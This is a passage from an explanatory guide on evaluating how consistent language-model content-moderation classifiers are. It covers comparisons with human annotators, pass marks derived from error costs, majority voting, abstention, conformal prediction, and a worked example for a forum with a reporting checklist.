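3. The evaluator calculates the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. A statistical test checks whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
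5. The evaluator repeats this for each person and corrects for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose that one moderator and the model do equally well on 80 of 100 messages, the moderator does better on 12, and the model does better on 8. The moderator then does at least as well as the model on 0.92 of the messages, and the model does at least as well as the moderator on 0.88. The difference is 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.045. The model wins with an allowance of 0.15, which is about 2.5 standard errors above the difference, but not with an allowance of 0.1, which is only 1.3 above. A model can therefore pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it would replace, and the forum should choose the allowance before it sees the results.

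Calderon and colleagues also prove that a model that always gives the majority label does at least as well as every person on every item. Such a model would not show when a message had split the moderators three to two. The test is therefore suitable for choosing a model to supply single labels, but not one to reflect disagreement.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for data in which different people labelled different items. The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one with the model's label. The model passes if the evaluator can be 95% confident that the replacement lowers Krippendorff's alpha by less than a tenth of the human disagreement, defined as 1 minus the human alpha. If the human alpha is 0.6, the drop must be less than 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04.

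The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets. When the models reasoned step by step, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The number rose to 95 when each model could use whichever prompting method worked best, though trying several methods also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Success depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human alpha was 0.90.

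One image dataset also had independent correct labels, which allowed a check on the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

A pass is less meaningful when the human labels are unreliable. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random could pass when the human alpha was below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Calderon and colleagues advise a smaller allowance for their test when people agree less, but the formula in the newer test produces a larger one. A forum with inconsistent moderators should therefore be especially cautious about a pass on the newer test.

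A model can also pass for a whole group but match part of it poorly. In a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters. Only one of the four passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx raters.

Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the people. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) found that each of six human annotators agreed more with language models than with other people, and used this to justify treating models as the reference. Suppose two people each depart at random from a shared view on 20% of yes-or-no items. They agree with each other 68% of the time, but each agrees 80% of the time with a model that always gives the shared view. The higher agreement is a good reason to replace one of the people with the model, but it doesn't show that the shared view is right.

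The tests don't measure repeatability either, because they use one model label per item. If the model's labels change between runs, the verdict might change too, so the forum should repeat the test with labels from several runs.

### Guidance on human baselines

Cowley and colleagues found that published claims that machines outperform people often omit basic facts, such as how many people took part or how much their results varied. One such claim about classifying images relied on a single human annotator. Cowley and colleagues recommend running a pilot, recruiting people with the right level of expertise and reporting the variation between them. To compare repeatability, the evaluator also needs each person's answers from both sessions.

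*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, recommends that developers describe any human baseline by stating how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human and AI tests. If there was no human baseline, they should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that the reports included many of the recommended details inconsistently and left out a few entirely.

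Some human baselines are very weak. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling sessions. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.20 to 0.26 on four scales and 0.03 on a fifth, so matching one expert would prove very little. Averaging the ratings of eight to ten experts raised reliability to about 0.8 on the first four scales but only 0.30 on the fifth. The simulated clients rarely resisted the counsellor, so the experts had little chance to observe the skill that the fifth scale measures.

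The human baseline can also vary within one task. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts' median reliability on one set of conversations was 0.53 for empathy but 0.28 for fluency. A model that reached 0.48 on both would fall short of the experts on empathy but beat them on fluency.

People working alone may not be the right comparison. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object to evaluation that focuses on superhuman autonomous performance. The forum could also have its moderators work with the model, and should test that arrangement before deciding to replace the moderators.

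### Whether the human level is good enough

A model that is as consistent as people in a fair comparison may still not be reliable enough for the job. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* concluded that neither the human labels nor the machine labels were reliable enough to train a classifier. If moderators change 22% of their borderline verdicts, a model with the same rate is as repeatable as the current system, but a person facing a permanent ban could reasonably object to being judged by either.

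The forum can demand more than this from the model without applying a double standard if it demands the same from its moderators, for example by requiring a second opinion before every ban. The human level can also be higher than necessary. A model less consistent than the moderators might still be adequate for deciding which messages they read first.

Human consistency is useful evidence about whether a category is vague. It is also a fair benchmark for choosing between people and a model when both are tested under the same conditions. It doesn't show how much inconsistency is acceptable, because that depends on the harm the errors would do and the resources needed to prevent them.

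## How to set a pass mark and handle the cases that fail

A pass mark is the worst test result at which an evaluator would still use a classifier. The forum has to work out its pass mark from what it will do with the labels. It can't take the figure from its moderators' consistency or from a conventional kappa cut-off, because neither measures the harm a bad label does.

### From the use to a limit

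Suppose the forum wants its language model to remove abusive messages before any moderator has seen them. It decides that a mistake in either direction is about five times as bad as having a moderator review a message. If the label probability p for "abusive" is calibrated, and moderators get the reviewed cases right, an automatic removal has an expected loss of 5 × (1 − p), compared with 1 for a review. Removal is better when p is above 0.8. By the same reasoning, the model can leave a message up without review when p is below 0.2.

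If the forum counts a wrongful suspension as equal to 200 reviews, p has to be above 0.995 to suspend a writer automatically. Establishing that would take about 600 unanimous runs on one message, so the forum can rule out automatic suspensions before it tests anything. Camuffo and colleagues also advise against using a language model's labels where the harm from errors would outweigh the savings from automation, or where experts' disagreement is meaningful.

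Treating like cases differently is a problem in itself. Suppose two users post the same borderline joke and the model removes only one copy. Both labels may be defensible, but the user who lost the message still has a fair complaint. Pair disagreement measures how often two copies of the same message would get different labels.

The limit also depends on how many borderline cases there are. The forum gets 900 clear messages and 100 borderline ones a day, and it decides to tolerate at most 20 whose outcome would change on a second pass. A 1% limit on clear messages allows nine changes, and a 10% limit on borderline messages allows another ten. A single 2% limit on all messages would also allow 20, but it could hide a defect, because all 20 could be clear messages.

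Finally, users may be able to repost a removed message. A message with p = 0.6 gets past a single run 40% of the time, but if a user posts it three times, at least one copy gets through 78% of the time. Storing the verdict for each exact text stops identical copies, but not a copy with an extra comma.

### Why the pilot comes first

Zhu and Zhang set the limits in their audit of shared services before anyone had measured how noisy the readings were. The readings then fell far short of the two limits on rankings. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the requests would have shown that neither limit could be met. They now recommend measuring the noise in a pilot, simulating how often a good system and a bad one would pass, and finalizing the test only if the good system would pass at least 90% of the time and the bad one at most 10%.

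The forum's limit for clear messages is 1%. Suppose the pilot suggests that the model's true rate is about 0.25%. The table shows how often a model would pass at each of these rates.

| Test on clear messages, two runs each | Model at 0.25% passes | Model at 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 400 messages, at most one disagreement | 74% | 9% |
| 400 messages, at most two disagreements | 92% | 24% |
| 800 messages, at most four disagreements | 95% | 10% |

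Only the test with 800 messages meets the standard. With 400, the forum would have to reject too many good models or accept too many bad ones.

An evaluator who looks at the noise first may choose a limit because the system can meet it. The evaluator can avoid this by deriving the tolerance from the use, as above, and relying on the pilot only to decide the size and form of the test. If the pilot shows that the system can't meet the tolerance, the forum should change the system or the use. Once the test is fixed, Zhu and Zhang also forbid repeating it until the answers agree, dropping runs that don't fit, and adding a majority vote afterwards.

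Other fields have worked this way for decades. Zhu and Zhang cite a car-industry handbook on measuring systems and an ISO standard on accepting or rejecting batches of goods from a sample. They found no one who had already applied the full procedure to a pass mark for a language model.

### What regulators ask for

In January 2025 the FDA, the US medical device regulator, published draft guidance for companies that want to sell devices containing AI. The agency asks for an evaluation of repeatability and reproducibility "when feasible, and appropriate", saying these studies help reviewers quantify the uncertainty in a device's outputs. A device that estimates something doctors already measure by an accepted method may need a dedicated precision study.

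Under the draft, companies should also set criteria for success and failure in advance and justify them clinically. If clinicians supply the reference labels, the company should assess how much those labels vary and whether that variation is within accepted norms for the task. Study plans should explain how the company will record which version of the device it used for each patient. The validation section doesn't set a required number of repeats or an acceptable rate of disagreement, and the whole document is nonbinding.

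It is less clear what the FDA will ask of devices built on generative AI, since, as the FDA has noted, their makers may intend them to give different outputs for the same input. The FDA asked how to evaluate these devices in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not even draft guidance. The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. For now, an evaluator can borrow the FDA's procedure but has to find the numbers elsewhere.

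### Voting

If a classifier fails on borderline items, the usual first remedy is to run it several times and take the majority label. The number of runs needed depends on how close p is to one half.

| Probability of the usual label in one run | Runs needed for the majority to match it 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 15 |
| 0.6 | about 65 |
| 0.55 | about 270 |
| 0.51 | about 6,800 |

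A vote over 15 runs cuts pair disagreement from 42% to under 10% at p = 0.7, but only from 50% to 45% at p = 0.55. Voting therefore helps most with moderately unstable items and very little with the closest ones. It also can't correct a wrong majority.

Zhu and Zhang simulated this remedy for their first campaign, with up to 500 samples for each measurement, or 748,000 requests in all. The simulated design failed to meet the limit all 500 times, because many of the solutions were tied or nearly so. In a simulation of the second campaign, where the model ranked ten solutions at once, two averages of five rankings matched exactly 98% of the time, and two averages of nine matched 99.9% of the time. But that simulation treated noise as swaps between neighbours in the ranking, which averaging removes well, so it doesn't show that averaging can settle real ties.

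Averaging can remove a bias if the evaluator knows its source and balances it across runs. In an early version of Zhu and Zhang's test, the model answered A for a correct solution and B for an incorrect one. When they swapped the letters, the rankings tended to reverse, with a median correlation of −0.63. Asking each question with both letter assignments and averaging the results cancels most of a preference for one letter. Averaging more runs with the original letters would not cancel it.

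### Deterministic serving

Batch-invariant software and a temperature of 0 can make a model return the same label every time, although the earlier audit found that heavy traffic can undo this. The forum then treats identical messages the same way and can reproduce a disputed decision when a user appeals. Both are useful, but consistent treatment doesn't show that the labels are correct, because the forum could also achieve it by tossing a coin once for each borderline message and recording the result.

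When the model gives its label in one token without reasoning, greedy decoding picks the label that would win a vote over unlimited runs. Near p = 0.5, an extra comma could still reverse that label. A repeat test would show no disagreement, so the evaluator should also test each message against a copy with a trivial change. The evaluator has to read the token probabilities to see which messages are close to 0.5.

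### Clearer rules

A clearer rule can move messages away from the boundary, which voting and deterministic serving don't do. The forum might decide that mocking praise for a mistake counts as an insult unless the thread shows that the users are friends. The "genius" message then becomes a clear case if the classifier can see the thread. If such rules cut the number of borderline messages from 100 to 40 a day, and the model's pair disagreement on them stays at 50%, the number that change label falls from 50 to 20.

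The new rule also creates new borderline cases, such as two users who joked together once last year. A rule can leave fewer borderline cases and still draw the line in the wrong place. For example, a list of banned words would leave almost nothing to judgment, but it would have the same faults as the swear-word filter described earlier. After any rule change, the forum needs to relabel its test messages, because some of the old reference labels will be wrong.

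### Abstention

In selective classification, a classifier labels only the items it is confident about and abstains on the rest, which go to someone else. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes this as a pair of functions, one that predicts a label and one that decides whether to release it. The two main measures are *coverage*, the share of items that get a label, and *selective risk*, which for plain labels is the error rate among those items. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 of the forum's messages.

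| Confidence required | Messages labelled | Wrong labels | Error rate among labelled messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 0.7 | 940 | 26 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 890 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |

Most of the benefit comes from withholding the first hundred or so messages. After that, the forum gives up a lot of coverage to remove a few errors, and the last four are wrong answers given with near-certain confidence. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains that researchers often summarise the trade-off in one number, the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage. The forum should instead look at accuracy at the coverage levels it can accept, because the area includes levels it would never use.

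*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces the theory to El-Yaniv and Wiener. They showed in 2010 that, under certain conditions, a classifier can make no errors on the items it labels while its coverage approaches 100% as the data grow. One condition is that the labels contain no noise. Borderline items violate this condition because the moderators would label the same item differently on different days.

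The forum also has to decide what to do with replies it can't read. Zhu and Zhang lost two rounds of data because safety checks in their software allowed anything they didn't recognise. An unreadable reply should go to a moderator instead of counting as "acceptable" by default.

### What the guarantees promise

The error rate in the third row of the table may not stay at 1%, because nine errors in 890 messages are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 1.8%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the forum would need about 300 labelled messages with no errors, or a larger sample with a few errors. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv developed a method for neural networks that accounts for this uncertainty, so that the error rate stays below a chosen level with high probability.

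Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee. It gives each message a set of labels, using a calibration sample of messages that have trusted labels and played no part in training. For the forum's trained classifier, it would work like this:

1. For each calibration message, compute a surprise score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true label.
2. With 99 messages and a target of 90%, take the 90th smallest score as the cut-off. In general, with n messages and an allowed miss rate of α, it is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
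3. For a new message, keep every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.65, so a label stays if its probability is at least 0.35. The "genius" message, with 0.54 for "abusive" and 0.46 for "acceptable", keeps both labels and goes to a moderator. The message with 0.97 for "abusive" keeps only that label.

The set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. If the new message comes from the same source as the other 99, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true no matter how bad the classifier is, but a bad classifier will keep both labels more often.

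The 90% guarantee is an average over all messages, so the error rate can be higher than 10% for some of them. A set with both labels always contains the true one. If 30% of messages keep both, all the misses fall among the other 70%, where the error rate could be 14% (10/70). With 900 clear messages and 100 borderline ones, the guarantee would also allow nine misses on the clear messages and 91 on the borderline ones.

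*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) deals with the first problem by bounding the error rate among labelled messages directly. For a target of 1%, each wrong label counts as a loss of 0.99, each right label as a gain of 0.01, and each abstention as zero. The error rate is at most 1% exactly when the total gains at least equal the total losses, so it takes 99 right labels to offset one error. Raising the threshold removes right labels as well as wrong ones, so it can increase or decrease the net loss. The proof therefore relies on the method being stable, meaning roughly that adding or removing one calibration message barely changes the result.

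All these guarantees depend on the assumption that future messages resemble the calibration sample. A new slang term, a model update or a user who keeps resubmitting a message can break that assumption. The guarantees also depend on treating the calibration labels as correct, so they cover only agreement with the moderators.

The 2026 method also assumes that the label and the confidence both come from deterministic models. A language model that samples its answers doesn't meet this assumption. In ordinary conformal prediction, the average guarantee still holds with fresh random draws for every message, because the calibration messages and the new ones are treated the same way. The guarantee is only an average, though, so the same message may get different results on different runs.

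### Who gets an abstention

According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), a confidence threshold withholds labels most often for the smallest groups of people because the model has less data about them. If abstention means a two-day wait for a moderator, speakers of a minority dialect would wait more often. The paper's own method relies partly on the larger groups that a small group belongs to, and abstains only when there is enough evidence to reject both possible labels for the small group. This separates truly mixed cases from those where the model has little data. Abstention can also help with fairness. The paper cites a 2021 proof by Schreuder and Chzhen that a classifier can't always satisfy certain fairness criteria if it has to decide every case.

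Researchers also disagree about whether a confidence threshold is the best way to choose what to withhold. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) recounts the argument that a threshold generally isn't the best way unless the classifier is as good as the data allow. For example, if the forum's model is confidently wrong about sarcasm, no threshold will catch those messages, but a separately trained rule could learn to withhold them. Such rules beat confidence thresholds in their proponents' experiments. However, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that when developers train language models to abstain, most of the apparent gain comes from better answers, not better decisions about when to abstain. A forum should try the simpler confidence threshold first and check by hand which errors get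 past it.

### The second boundary

Suppose the model labels each message ten times. The forum removes the message if at least nine labels are "abusive", leaves it up if at most one is, and otherwise asks a moderator. A message with p = 0.9 has only a 74% chance of being removed (0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1), even though its p matches the nine-in-ten threshold. The other 26% of the time, it goes to a moderator.

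| p | One run: chance that two results differ | Nine-in-ten rule: chance of automatic removal | Nine-in-ten rule: chance that two results differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 99.6% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 91% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 74% | 39% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 38% | 47% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 15% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1% | 4% |

The rule moves the least stable point from p = 0.5 to about p = 0.84, with a matching point at 0.16. More runs would narrow the unstable zone but not remove it. For example, if the rule required 90 labels out of 100, a message with p = 0.9 would qualify 58% of the time.

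With one run, though, an unlucky draw decides whether a message stays up or comes down, while with the nine-in-ten rule it mostly decides whether a person looks at the message first. Similarly, when fingerprint examiners changed their decisions, most of the changes were to "no conclusion" rather than to the opposite verdict. The nine-in-ten rule also makes resubmission much less useful. A message with p = 0.6 gets past a single run 40% of the time, but the rule leaves it up automatically only 0.2% of the time.

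The moderators who receive these messages aren't perfectly consistent either. If one moderator changes 22% of borderline verdicts on a second look, sending a message to one moderator replaces the model's variation with the moderator's. Using two moderators, with a third if they disagree, would cut the rate of changed verdicts to about 8%, assuming that each moderator has the same chance of reaching a given verdict. The forum should therefore apply its limit to the outcome of the whole process, not just to the model's verdicts.

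### A verdict for the forum

The forum now tests the model for automatic removals against the limits set above. All the results are invented. The model passes on clear messages because two runs disagree on only 2 of 800.

For the borderline test, the forum uses 400 messages that its moderators had disagreed on. For simplicity, suppose these fall into five equal groups, with p at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The forum compares four arrangements by sending each message through twice, and then sending through a copy with a trivial change. On each test, the answer may change for at most 10% of the messages.

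| Arrangement | Same message, different outcome | Altered copy, different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 34% | 35% |
| Majority of 15 runs | 14% | 16% |
| Deterministic serving | 0% | 13% |
| Nine-in-ten rule, then two or three moderators | 6% | 7% |

Only the last arrangement passes both tests, with 95% intervals of 4% to 9% and 5% to just under 10%. Deterministic serving would have passed if the forum had tested only identical messages.

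The forum then checks the automatic labels on 3,000 messages drawn at random, about 300 of them borderline. The model labels 2,810 and sends the rest to moderators. A panel finds 15 of the labels wrong, or 0.5%, and the true error rate is probably below 0.8%. But 13 of the 15 errors are among the 107 borderline messages that the model labelled, an error rate of 12%. Some of these messages have a p of only 0.7 and happened to get nine matching labels. Since the forum counts one mistake as equal to five reviews, a review is the better choice only when the error rate is above 20%. The upper end of the estimate for borderline messages is about 19%, so the model narrowly passes.

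The rule sends about 64 of the 100 daily borderline messages to moderators and almost none of the clear ones. With a third moderator for split decisions, that comes to about 142 reviews a day, and the moderators have time for 150.

The forum approves automatic removals under the nine-in-ten rule. It tells users when no person has seen the message, offers them an appeal, and stores each verdict so identical copies get the same result. Moderators still decide suspensions. Because two of the margins are so small, the forum repeats the random check every month, and it repeats the whole test if the model, the instructions or the rule on abuse changes. If the number of borderline messages rises by more than about 5%, the moderators will run out of time, and the forum will need a clearer rule or more moderators.

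### A reporting checklist

A report on such a test should include enough detail for a reader to repeat the test and to disagree with the verdict. Zhu and Zhang recommend including several of these details.

- The use of the labels, the cost of each kind of mistake, the limits, and the date on which the evaluator fixed them.
- The number of clear and borderline items, who decided which were which, and the mix expected in real use.
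- The exact model version requested, the version named in each reply, and whether the provider, or only the evaluator, could have changed the model.
- The full instructions, the settings, and evidence that the service applied them.
- The number of runs, the time between them, and the treatment of refusals and unreadable replies.
- Pair disagreement for clear and borderline items separately, with confidence intervals.
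- Every alternative wording or design tried, including those that gave unwelcome results.
- The source of the reference labels, and how often the people who supplied them changed their own answers.
- For a system that abstains, its coverage, its error rate on labelled items by stratum and by group of users, and how often the same item is labelled on one pass and withheld on the next.
- The verdict for each use, and the events that would trigger a new test.
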